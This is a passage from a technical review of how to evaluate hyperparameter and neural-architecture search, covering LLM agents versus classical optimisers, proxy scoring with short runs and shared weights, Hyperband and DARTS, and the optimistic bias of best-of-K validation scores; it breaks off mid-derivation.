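Lindauer and Hutter ask for two baselines, random sampling and random search. Random sampling draws one architecture and returns it, so its average score shows how good the search space is. Random search tests many architectures and keeps the best, so a method has to beat random search to show that its way of choosing candidates helps.

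The budget should cover everything a method does before it returns a result. If a team runs $k$ searches of length $T_{\text{search}}$, spends $T_{\text{valid}}$ checking each result and trains the winner for $T_{\text{final}}$, the total is

$$k\,(T_{\text{search}}+T_{\text{valid}})+T_{\text{final}}.$$

A team that runs an agent four times for 12 hours and reports the best run has used at least 48 hours, not 12.

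Good default settings can account for most of a search method's apparent gain. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) compares an LLM with classical search on tabular data at equal budgets. The LLM had good settings within very few trials because it started from a good default configuration. Its own proposals added at most 0.4 percentage points to the cross-validation score and brought no measurable gain on held-out data. Classical search from the same default caught up within a few trials and then overtook the LLM.

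Tuning effort is harder to equalise, because much of an agent's tuning goes into its prompt. In *Building the Harness Automatically* (Heldt, 2026), an agent practised by writing and testing optimisers, then condensed the lessons into 197 words of advice. Language models without such advice did much worse than strong classical optimisers when trials were few. The advice cut Gemini Flash's regret, the gap between its best result and the true optimum, by 48%. This brought the model into the range of Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process on the type of problem used for practice.

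A comparison may therefore underrate the agent if it uses the first prompt somebody wrote, and will overrate it if the prompt was refined on the test problems. Heldt froze the prompt before the evaluation and found that it also helped on three new kinds of problem. White and colleagues similarly recommend tuning a NAS method on one dataset, then keeping its settings fixed on all the others.

### Nine methods with 24 hours each

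Ferreira, Hutter and colleagues followed most of these rules in their comparison on the autoresearch task. They built the search space by automatically collecting every top-level variable in `train.py` that had a capitalised name and a fixed value. This gave 14 hyperparameters, whose ranges were set by hand: the model's depth, two settings for its width, two batch sizes, four learning rates, weight decay, three settings for the learning-rate schedule and the attention pattern.

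All nine methods started from Karpathy's default configuration, with 24 hours of GPU time for each of three runs. Eight of them searched the 14 hyperparameters:

- the classical optimisers TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES, and random search
- the two versions of LLAMBO
- an agent that reads the trial history and proposes the next settings
- Centaur, a new hybrid of CMA-ES and a language model

The ninth was an agent that could rewrite anything in `train.py`. The main runs used Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model. The team also tried Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in the code-editing agent and in Centaur.

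| Method | Language model | Mean best score (lower is better) | Standard deviation | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| Centaur | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9767 | 0.0013 | 20% |
| TPE | – | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent | Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | – | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
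| CMA-ES | – | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| Code-editing agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 | 0.0004 | 3% |
| LLAMBO, as in its original paper | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | – | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9882 | 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent limited to 14 hyperparameters | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

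On the fixed list of hyperparameters, the three classical optimisers beat all three methods that relied on a language model alone, two of which did worse than random search. The code-editing agent did better, but only with a capable model. It reached just 0.9910 with Qwen3.5-0.8B, almost exactly where it started. It reached 0.9814 with the 27B model, though classical methods found similarly good settings about four times as fast. With Opus 4.6, it matched TPE.

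### Do out-of-memory failures explain the ranking?

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that avoiding out-of-memory failures mattered more than trying varied settings. The failure rates of TPE and LLAMBO are consistent with this conclusion. More capable models also wrote code that failed less often. The code-editing agent ran out of memory in 19% of trials with the 0.8B model, 12% with the 27B model and 3–5% with the two frontier models.

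The failure rate is probably more a sign of whether a method learns from its results than a cause of its final score. Each failure used less than 30 seconds of the budget, so random search still completed about 250 of the 568 trials it started, while TPE completed about 280 of 317. Thirty extra completed trials can hardly account for TPE's lead. A low failure rate also doesn't guarantee a good result. The agent limited to 14 hyperparameters almost never failed and came last, while SMAC failed in 36% of trials and came close to TPE.

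### How Centaur works

Centaur lets a language model see what CMA-ES has learned. Each trial has four steps:

1. CMA-ES draws a candidate from its normal distribution.
2. With a probability of 30%, the language model steps in. It receives this candidate, the distribution's mean, step size and covariance matrix, the five best configurations and the last 20 trials. It can replace the candidate with its own.
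3. The system trains the model and scores it.
4. CMA-ES updates its distribution with the result, whichever of the two proposed the candidate.

CMA-ES suits this arrangement because its state is easy to put into a prompt. The mean is a configuration, the step size is one number and the covariance matrix is a labelled table. The densities in TPE would be much harder to describe.

In one trial, CMA-ES proposed long-range attention in every layer, a total batch of 133,143 tokens and a learning rate of 0.208 for one group of parameters. The language model changed these to short-range attention, 131,072 tokens and 0.3, and the result was the best configuration so far. Short-range attention saves memory, and 131,072 is a power of two, which suits the hardware, but CMA-ES starts without this information.

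The language model nearly always replaced the candidate when allowed to. In the one run that Ferreira and colleagues examined closely, it made 88 of 275 proposals and produced 6 of the 24 new incumbents, so 7% of its proposals succeeded, compared with 10% of those from CMA-ES. Its proposals may still have helped indirectly, since CMA-ES also learned from them. The standard deviation between runs was 0.0036 for CMA-ES alone and 0.0005 with the 27B model added.

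The team also varied the language model's share of the trials, with two runs for each share and three for the default of 30%:

| Share of trials | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9744 | 0.9758 |
| 20% | 0.9748 | 0.9748 |
| 30% | 0.9766 | 0.9763 |
| 50% | 0.9768 | 0.9746 |
| 80% | 0.9849 | 0.9902 |

When the language model was given 80% of the trials, the version with the larger model did worse than random search, so the language model seems to work best when used only occasionally. The table also casts some doubt on how much a stronger model adds. With 10% of the trials, the 0.8B model scored 0.9744, nearly as good as Opus 4.6's 0.9739 with 30%. That comparison favours the small model, however, because its score is the best from five shares. None of the nine methods gave the language model's trials to a second classical optimiser instead, so CMA-ES might have gained from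 any good source of outside proposals.

*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) describes an agent that runs the search and can consult a calibrated surrogate for every decision. The surrogate-assisted agent that reached 0.934 in *Large Discovery Models* also beat Karpathy's original loop, which stopped improving at about 0.977 after roughly 255 runs on the same hardware. Both could edit code, so combining an agent with a surrogate can also help when the search isn't limited to a fixed list of hyperparameters.

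### How firm the ranking is

With three runs per method, chance alone can produce sizeable differences. If two methods have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the standard error of the difference between their means is $\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/3}$. Applied to the scores above, this gives:

| Comparison | Difference | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPE ahead of random search | 0.0105 | 0.0016 | 6.4 |
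| TPE ahead of the original LLAMBO | 0.0094 | 0.0026 | 3.6 |
| Centaur with Opus 4.6 ahead of TPE | 0.0029 | 0.0013 | 2.2 |
| TPE ahead of code editing with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0046 | 0.0029 | 1.6 |
| TPE ahead of code editing with Opus 4.6 | 0.0002 | 0.0019 | 0.1 |

With so few runs, a conventional significance test needs a ratio of at least 2.8. The evidence that TPE beats random search is therefore strong, and LLAMBO's deficit is probably real. But the study does not show that TPE beats an agent that can edit code, and it gives at most weak evidence that Centaur beats TPE.

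The comparison has other limitations. Each score is the best of several hundred results on the same validation text, with no separate test set, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic. The 24 hours include training time but not the time or money spent on the language models, so the methods had equal GPU budgets but not equal costs. The language models date from early 2026, Qwen ran with its reasoning mode off, and no agent could look up papers or documentation. Switching from Qwen3.5-27B to Opus 4.6 improved the code-editing agent's score from 0.9814 to 0.9770, so a current model might well move it past TPE.

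The ranking of the classical methods may not hold on other tasks either. *AgentHPOBench* (2026) covers 30 tuning tasks with a small number of trials. Random search scored 0.325 (higher is better) and TPE 0.298, a difference well within the margin of error. Two small open-weight agents scored 0.089 and 0.112. When trials are few, TPE has little history to learn from, so an agent that beats TPE may still not beat random search.

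### Four agents with the same model and time

Auto-MD-bench, the set of 15 medical prediction tasks, compares agents with each other under stricter conditions. Zhou and colleagues gave all four agents the same language model, the same kind of virtual machine and no internet access, and ran each agent three times on every task. The 12-hour limit was wall-clock time, so an agent that spent longer waiting for its language model had less time to train. They also raised AIDE's step limit, which would otherwise have ended some searches early.

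Zhou and colleagues included a baseline without search. It used gradient-boosted trees, or a small neural network for survival data, with fixed hyperparameters, and averaged 0.487. Codex and autoresearch both averaged about 0.52 and each beat the baseline on 14 of the 15 tasks, but AIDE averaged slightly less than the baseline after 12 hours of searching. The comparison did not include random search or a classical AutoML tool run for the same 12 hours, so ordinary tuning might also achieve the best agents' gain of 0.03.

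The ranking also depends on what the benchmark measures. A medical model should be well calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk go on to have the event. The average calibration error was 0.086 for Codex, 0.075 for autoresearch and 0.027 for the simple baseline. Much of the difference came from agents that submitted patients' ranks as if they were probabilities. On most tasks this does not lower the main score, which depends only on the order of the patients.

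When Zhou and colleagues added calibration error to the stated objective on one diabetes task, the average error fell from 0.172 to 0.016. The agents ranked patients about as well as before.

### Agents and human experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how efficiently current models choose experiments. It compares models with people on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as improving training data or fine-tuning a model. The tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one that they did not use, in which the participant chooses 500 million tokens of web text in nine languages to train a small language model.

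Two agents divide the work so that the choice of experiments can be separated from programming skill. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words and reads the report. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The Researcher receives validation scores but never test scores, and it has 40 hours of computing on one H100 GPU. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the baseline.

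The measure is close to the multiple that Li and Talwalkar proposed, with an expert in place of random search:

$$M=\frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}.$$

Here $s$ is the final test score of the weaker run, and $C$ is the GPU time each run needed to reach $s$. The weaker run counts as having used its whole budget. If the expert finishes at a certain score after 40 hours and the model passes that score after 20, then $M=2$.

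Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average multiple of 2.3 over six runs per task. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results differed enormously between tasks. The baseline was demanding because it compared the average of the model's runs with the best expert on each task. But the tasks suit automated search because scoring is quick and has little noise. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring function and the validation data from the model. This roughly halved the multiple for Claude Opus 5.0, from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the effect.

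On the same four tasks with normal scoring, the older Opus 4.5 reached only 0.14, an eighth of Opus 5.0's figure. Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the autoresearch comparison, fell between the two, so that comparison probably underrates today's agents. Across all the models tested, the final score relative to the expert's doubled about every 15 months, while the efficiency multiple has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

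TasteVal's budget, like the one in the autoresearch study, leaves out the language model's computation. In runs with Opus 4.8, all language model calls together cost an average of $190 per run, while 40 GPU-hours cost $100 at the price Jaffe and Sherburn assume. A comparison at equal GPU budgets can therefore leave out most of an agent's cost. Human experts still cost far more, averaging $9,123 per run including salary, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5.

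TasteVal has no random search or classical optimiser as a baseline, but it shows what kinds of ideas the agents used. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the agents' final submissions. Most of those with a multiple below 0.5 were tuned versions of known recipes, while most of the more efficient ones combined several published techniques. None contained an invented component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions.

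The experts were still better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest of them used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

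## Scoring candidates with short runs, small models and shared weights

Repeating an experiment to measure its noise, as the best experts did, uses compute that could have tested another idea, and so does training every candidate in full. Zoph and Le's search trained 12,800 networks, and nobody has the compute to train a large language model that many times. Most searches therefore rank candidates by a proxy score, which takes less compute to measure than the result it stands in for. Searches usually get this score by training for less time, training a smaller model, or having all candidates share one set of weights. Each of these methods can change which candidate looks best.

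### Rank correlation

A proxy doesn't have to predict the final score, as long as it puts the candidates in the right order. NAS researchers usually check this with Kendall's rank correlation, which *DSNAS* (2020) defines as

$$\tau=\frac{2\,(N_{\text{same}}-N_{\text{opposite}})}{N(N-1)}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of candidates, $N_{\text{same}}$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $N_{\text{opposite}}$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings about 0 and reversed rankings −1. Without ties, the two rankings agree on a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of the pairs.

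Suppose a search has five candidates and two proxies to choose from:

| Candidate | Error after full training | Error after a short run | Error of a smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% |
| B | 5.2% | 16.0% | 9.8% |
| C | 5.5% | 14.0% | 9.4% |
| D | 6.0% | 18.0% | 12.0% |
| E | 7.0% | 21.0% | 11.0% |

The short run wrongly ranks C ahead of A and B but orders the other eight pairs correctly, so $\tau=2(8-2)/20=0.6$. A search that relied on it would return C, which is third best. The smaller model also gets two pairs wrong and has the same $\tau$, but its mistakes are lower in the ranking and it correctly puts A first. A decent rank correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that a search will return the best candidate.

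This error differs from the noise in a validation score. Let $y(c)$ be candidate $c$'s true error after full training. The search observes

$$\hat{y}(c)=y(c)+b(c)+\varepsilon(c),$$

where $\varepsilon(c)$ is the noise from a finite validation set and $b(c)$ is the difference between the true errors of the cheap version and the fully trained one. A larger validation set shrinks $\varepsilon$, and with it the optimism that comes from picking the best of many noisy scores, but leaves $b$ unchanged. In the table, $b$ for the short run is 10.0 points for A and 8.5 for C, so C would win even with unlimited validation data. If $b$ were the same for every candidate, it would do no harm.

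### Successive halving

One way to limit the damage is to use cheap scores only to eliminate candidates, and give the survivors longer runs. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, applied a method called successive halving to this problem. It gives every candidate a small budget, drops the worst half, gives the rest more training and repeats until one remains. Many versions keep the best third instead of the best half. With 27 candidates and a full run of 81 epochs (passes over the training data), the search looks like this:

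| Round | Candidates | Epochs for each | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 4 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The total is 324 epochs, compared with 2,187 for training all 27 candidates fully. If each survivor continues from its saved weights instead of starting again, the total falls to 243.

In the five-candidate example, sending the best two from the short run to full training would have found A. But a candidate that starts slowly may be eliminated in the first round. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) explains when elimination is safe. If two candidates will finish with losses $\nu_1<\nu_2$, their order is certain only once each one's current loss is less than $(\nu_2-\nu_1)/2$ from its final value. For final losses of 0.30 and 0.34, each current loss must be within 0.02 of its final value. Candidates with similar final losses therefore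 need longer runs to separate, and so do candidates whose early losses are poor predictors of their final ones.

### Hyperband

Nobody knows in advance how long those runs must be. With a fixed budget, a researcher can test many candidates briefly or a few for longer, and the better choice depends on the problem. Hyperband tries several compromises in turn. For a full run of 81 epochs, it uses five versions of successive halving, each with new random candidates:

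| Candidates at the start | Epochs for each in round 1 | Rounds | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 5 | 405 |
| 27 | 3 | 4 | 324 |
| 9 | 9 | 3 | 243 |
| 6 | 27 | 2 | 324 |
| 5 | 81 | 1 | 405 |

Together they test 128 candidates using as much compute as 21 full runs. The last version is ordinary random search, so a few candidates get full training even if early scores are misleading.

When Li, Jamieson and colleagues tuned a small network to recognise handwritten digits, the version that started with 27 candidates did best, and Hyperband as a whole came close. On three harder image datasets, Hyperband was more than 20 times as fast as random search, and on two of them it was more than ten times as fast as standard Bayesian optimisation. On the third, Bayesian methods were competitive, and SMAC with early stopping of weak runs did better than Hyperband.

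Short runs rank candidates much more accurately on some problems than on others. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) compared the search scores of 40 networks that label the pixels of an image with their scores after longer training. Spearman's correlation, which compares each candidate's position in the two rankings, was 0.90 for random architectures and 0.73 for those the search had learned to select. The second group may have been harder to rank because its members were all fairly good. By contrast, *FairNAS* (2019) cites a method based on incomplete training whose Kendall correlation averaged only 0.47.

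The LLM agent in *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) also stops unpromising training runs early, which made its search up to 2.4 times as sample-efficient.

### Weight sharing and DARTS

Weight sharing saves much more compute because the candidates aren't trained separately. The search trains one large network that contains every candidate. To score a candidate, it switches off the rest of the network and measures the remaining part on validation data. *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019) reports that ENAS introduced this approach in 2018 and cut the compute for a search from thousands of GPU-days to about one.

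DARTS goes further and turns the choice of architecture into a set of continuous numbers. In an ordinary network, each connection in a cell performs one operation, such as a convolution, pooling or a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged. In DARTS, each connection performs all of them and adds up the results. The output at position $j$ is

$$x^{(j)}=\sum_{i<j}\sum_{o\in\mathcal{O}}\frac{\exp(\alpha_o^{i,j})}{\sum_{o'\in\mathcal{O}}\exp(\alpha_{o'}^{i,j})}\;o\big(x^{(i)}\big),$$

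where $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of operations and $\alpha_o^{i,j}$ controls how much operation $o$ contributes on the connection from $i$ to $j$. A connection might be 50% convolution, 30% pooling and 20% skip connection.

The search then becomes the usual two-level NAS problem, with $\alpha$ in place of a discrete architecture. Solving the inner problem exactly would mean training the network to completion after every change to $\alpha$. DARTS instead alternates between two small steps:

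1. Adjust $\alpha$ to lower the loss on a batch of validation data.
2. Adjust the weights $w$ to lower the loss on a batch of training data.

At the end of the search, DARTS keeps the operations with the largest shares, deletes the others and trains the resulting network from scratch. The search takes about as much compute as training one network.

### Why shared weights ranked candidates badly

By 2019, several groups had noticed that these searches were often no better than random. Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the shared weights. They cut a space of recurrent networks down to 32 architectures so that they could measure how well every one performed, and trained each ten times. This took about 5,000 GPU-hours. For convolutional networks, they used the published results of NAS-Bench-101.

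The correlation between the shared-weight rankings and the true rankings was −0.004 for the recurrent networks and 0.195 for the convolutional ones. The rankings therefore agreed on about 50% and 60% of pairs, respectively, compared with 50% for guessing. When the team trained convolutional candidates separately, the search clearly beat random sampling, so the shared-weight scores were at least part of the problem. This may also explain why random search with shared weights did about as well as DARTS in Li and Talwalkar's tests, since a better way of choosing candidates helps little when the scores are uninformative.

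*SGAS* (2019) also found weak or negative correlations between the search and final rankings for two versions of DARTS (0.16 and −0.29). *Fitting the Search Space of Weight-sharing NAS with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) ranked 10,000 architectures using a shared network trained for 150 epochs, then trained the network for another tenth of an epoch and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.547, so stopping the search slightly later could have changed which architecture it picked.

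Even separate training does not give a perfectly stable ranking. In *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020), repeated rounds of separate training for 64 architectures agreed with a correlation of about 0.71, which is a more realistic target than 1. Shared-weight rankings in the same study ranged from highly correlated with the true ranking to negatively correlated. The training method also matters. Yu and colleagues mention earlier work by Bender and colleagues that found a strong correlation when the shared network was trained differently, though only on a small sample of architectures.

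### DARTS and skip connections

DARTS could also fail while its own objective kept improving. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (Zela, Elsken and colleagues, 2020) tested it on four simplified search spaces and three image datasets. In three of the spaces, DARTS filled the cells almost entirely with skip connections, which have no parameters to learn. In the fourth, one of the two options replaced the signal with random noise, and DARTS chose noise for five of the eight operations in one cell.

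The shared network's validation error fell throughout these searches. But when the team periodically trained the current best architecture from scratch, the test error of these architectures first fell and then rose. In a space of just 81 architectures, DARTS came close to the best one, then moved away from it after about 40 of the 50 epochs.

Zela and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that $\alpha$ overfits the validation data. The second is that the final step, which deletes all but the strongest operations, changes the network the search optimised. This change does the most harm where the validation loss curves sharply, because a small move in $\alpha$ can then raise the loss a lot. More validation data might reduce the overfitting, but the final step would still change the network.

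Stopping when the validation error rises would not help, because it never does. The team instead tracked how sharply the loss curved and stopped when the curvature grew too fast. This lowered the mean test error in all 12 combinations of space and dataset, though some of the gains were within the noise. The CIFAR-10 results, each averaged over three runs, were:

| Options for each connection | DARTS, test error | DARTS with early stopping |
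|---|---|---|
| Two preselected operations | 4.66% | 3.05% |
| Convolution or skip connection | 4.42% | 3.41% |
| Convolution, skip connection or nothing | 4.12% | 3.71% |
| Convolution or noise | 6.95% | 4.17% |

DARTS also searches with a smaller network than the one it finally builds. Yang and colleagues found that the ranking of architectures changes when the number of cells increases from 8 to 20.

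### What a five-minute run rewards

Autoresearch trains every candidate separately, so it avoids the problems of shared weights. But its objective is the score of a model with about 50 million parameters after five minutes on one GPU. Suppose a change helps the model learn more from each token but makes each training step take 20% longer. The model then trains on 17% fewer tokens in five minutes, and the agent may reject a change that would have helped in a longer run. The time limit also favours learning-rate schedules that finish within five minutes.

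The best candidate therefore depends on the hardware. The New Guard, a website, reports 127 autoresearch experiments on a laptop GPU with a third of the memory that the default setup assumes. Every more sophisticated technique made the score worse, and only changes that made the model faster improved it. This is one hobbyist's experience, but it is unsurprising, since a slow GPU has time for few training steps.

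Longer runs leave time for fewer candidates, as in Hyperband. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent 20 GPU-hours to find the smallest language model that met a loose quality limit. With 20-minute runs, the agent tested 60 candidates and found the smallest model. Runs of up to 100 minutes gave better predictions but larger models.

### Do agents' improvements hold at larger scale?

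In the best-known success, Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes on a 12-layer version of nanochat, his small language-model project, and kept about 20. Applying them all to a 24-layer version cut the time needed to match the benchmark score of GPT-2, a 2019 model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). Karpathy said in a Hacker News comment that a second round cut the time to 1.65 hours, after he told the agent to look for ideas in a related project.

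The 11% saving in the first round shows that the changes helped together, though some may have contributed nothing. The conditions were also favourable, because in nanochat a user sets the number of layers and the code adjusts the width, learning rates and length of training to match. This reduces the risk that settings tuned on the small model will be wrong for the larger one. Maximal update parametrisation is a better-known method with the same purpose, which *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes as keeping training stable as a network gets wider. The nanochat leaderboard also requires improvements to work at different depths.

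Auto-Research Arena tested longer training instead of larger models. Agents searched with 10-minute runs for programs that reached a set quality using as little time, data or as few weight updates as possible. Chen, Ge and colleagues then trained six of the winners from scratch for 60 minutes, alongside the original program:

| What the search minimised | Search system | Saving at 30 minutes | Ahead of the original until | Bits per byte at 60 minutes |
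|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | Sequential Search | 28.5% | 44 min | 0.9662 |
| Training time | AutoScientists | 34.5% | 46 min | 0.9647 |
| Training tokens | GEAR | 43.3% | 51 min | 0.9478 |
| Training tokens | Sequential Search | 34.4% | 42 min | 0.9765 |
| Weight updates | AutoScientists | 30.1% | – | 0.9409 |
| Weight updates | Sequential Search | 39.6% | – | 0.9365 |
| Original program | – | – | – | 0.9295 |

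The saving is how much less time or data, or how many fewer updates, the new program needed than the original to reach the new program's 30-minute score. By that measure, the improvements lasted well beyond the 10 minutes of the search, but by 60 minutes all six new programs were behind the original.

Part of the reason is that the agents had tuned the learning-rate schedule to a short run. The rate reached its minimum after about 27 minutes in GEAR's program and zero after about 24 minutes in AutoScientists' time-saving program, so further training could add little. A longer schedule might have preserved some of the advantage. The agents had also searched for the least training needed to reach a modest score, rather than the best score after an hour.

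The ideas were more useful than the finished programs. The team collected the agents' discoveries and gave them to a new search that used one-hour runs and optimised model quality. The resulting program scored 0.9112 bits per byte with the same number of parameters as the original. With the same total computation, its training loss was 2.8% lower. But the agent could adapt the ideas and test them at the longer budget, so this result doesn't show that the 10-minute scores ranked them correctly.

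Architecture changes can be harder to transfer, partly because the gains are small. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) follows an agent that designed image classifiers on small datasets and then moved to the much larger ImageNet, where 18 ideas led to only two accepted improvements. The larger improvement raised validation accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91% after 100 epochs. Full training added about 1.35 points to the new architecture, five times as much as the improvement. If the older architecture gained 0.3 points more than the new one from full training, the order would reverse.

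### Small models need more tuning

A small-scale test can also mislead because small models are more sensitive to hyperparameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models of different sizes with randomly chosen hyperparameter settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

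This affects attempts to predict large models from small ones. Researchers often fit a scaling law such as

$$\mathcal{L}(p,d)=\epsilon+\frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}}+\frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}},$$

where $p$ is the number of parameters, $d$ is the amount of data, $\epsilon$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and the other symbols are constants to estimate. With 4 or 16 hyperparameter settings per model size, Lourie and colleagues could not see the law in their results. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it predicted larger models accurately.

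An agent that tests a new layer once, with the incumbent's learning rate, does far less tuning than this. It may reject the layer because the learning rate is wrong for it, or keep a change that merely compensates for poor settings. Some of the tuning gains it finds at small scale may also shrink in a larger model, which is less sensitive to those settings. The study's largest models had 268 million parameters, so its results don't show how far this trend continues.

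In a careful small-scale comparison, Lourie and colleagues tested whether a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, works better with its normalisation layers before or after the main operations. Researchers originally took nearly three years to settle on putting them before. The team compared the two designs at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, with at least 128 hyperparameter settings for each design and size. The whole comparison used about as much compute as a handful of runs with a billion-parameter model.

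Lourie and colleagues found that normalising first was easier to tune and scaled better over the sizes they tested. Predictions for much larger models were less certain. If both designs had the same $\epsilon$, normalising first stayed ahead, but if each had its own, normalising afterwards eventually appeared to win. Small errors in estimating $\epsilon$ can change which design is predicted to win, so they place more weight on comparisons near the sizes they trained.

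## Why the best validation score is too optimistic

Validation scores contain noise even when a search trains every candidate in full, so the winner may have scored best partly by luck. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) shows how much harm this can do.

One experiment used 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each, drawn from a known distribution, which made it possible to estimate each model's true error as well. On each dataset, a search adjusted a classifier's hyperparameters step by step to lower its cross-validation error. On average, this error fell throughout the search. The true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the later steps fitted the hyperparameters to peculiarities of the 64 examples.

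The same thing happened on real data. Cawley and Talbot tested two ways for the classifier to measure how similar a new example is to the training examples. The simple version has one scale for all the features, and the flexible version has a separate scale for each. The flexible version is the same as the simple one when all its scales are equal, so its best possible setting is at least as good. Yet it had a significantly lower test error on only one of 13 benchmark datasets. On eight of the 13, it had the lower cross-validation error but the higher test error.

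The largest difference was on a heart-disease dataset with 170 training examples and 13 features. The flexible version cut the cross-validation error, a sum of squared errors, from 42.6 to 37.0, but its test error was higher, at 22.8% against 16.7% for the simple version. The flexible version had 14 hyperparameters to tune, compared with two for the simple version, so the search had many more ways to fit noise.

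In these experiments, the winner's score overstates how good the winner is, which is selection bias. Separately, the search may end with a worse candidate than one it had already found.

### The expected best of K scores

Suppose a search tries $K$ candidates that all have the same true accuracy $\mu$. Candidate $k$ scores $\mu+\varepsilon_k$, where the error $\varepsilon_k$ has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the validation sets the search might have used. Each score is unbiased by itself, but the search reports the highest one, which overstates the accuracy by $\mathbb{E}[\max_k\varepsilon_k]$ on average.

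*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023), a graduate text, gives a short proof of how large this can be. For normally distributed errors and any $s>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k\varepsilon_k\big]\le\frac{1}{s}\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{s\max_k\varepsilon_k}\big]\le\frac{1}{s}\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{s\varepsilon_k}\big]=\frac{\ln K}{s}+\frac{s\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The first step uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. The second replaces the largest of $K$ positive terms with the sum of all of them. The last uses the fact that $\mathbb{E}[e^{s\varepsilon_k}]=e^{s^2\sigma^2/2}$ for a normal error. The right-hand side is smallest when $s=\sqrt{2\ln K}/\sigma$, which gives

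$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k\varepsilon_k\big]\le\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}.$$

For a classifier with true accuracy $p$ and $n$ validation examples, $\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 80% accuracy and 2,000 examples, $\sigma$ is about 0.9 percentage points. For 100 candidates, $\sqrt{2\ln 100}$ is about 3.03, so the bound is about 2.7 points. The best validation score could therefore average up to 82.7% over repeated searches, even though every candidate would score 80% on new data.

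If the errors are independent, the expected excess is a little below the bound:

| Candidates | Expected excess with independent errors | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 points | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 2.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 1,000 | 2.9 points | 3.3 points |
| 10,000 | 3.4 points | 3.8 points |

The first few candidates add most of the bias. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the bound on the bias by only 41%. The amount of validation data has a stronger effect, since using four times as many examples halves the bound.

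$K$ includes every candidate that somebody scored and could have kept, even if no program recorded it. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* that people often try several ways of preparing their data, such as different treatments of missing values, without realising that this is also tuning. Their evaluation then leaves out this tuning, which makes the reported performance too optimistic.

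Cawley and Talbot measured how much a similar omission lowers the estimated error. They tuned two hyperparameters on a whole dataset, then cross-validated the chosen setting as if they had fixed it in advance. For comparison, they repeated the tuning inside each fold, using only that fold's training data. Tuning on the whole dataset gave a lower error on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 points. The differences between good classifiers on these datasets were often no larger than that.

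The derivation also assumes that the candidates do not depend on the validation data. This assumption fails under adaptive reuse, where a search uses earlier scores on the same data to choose new candidates.

### Why the real bias is usually smaller

The bound holds whether or not the errors are independent, but it can be far too high when they are not. Candidates in a search normally share one validation set. If it happens to contain many easy examples, every score rises together, and this does not help any candidate to win. One can write each error as

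$$\varepsilon_k=c+d_k,$$

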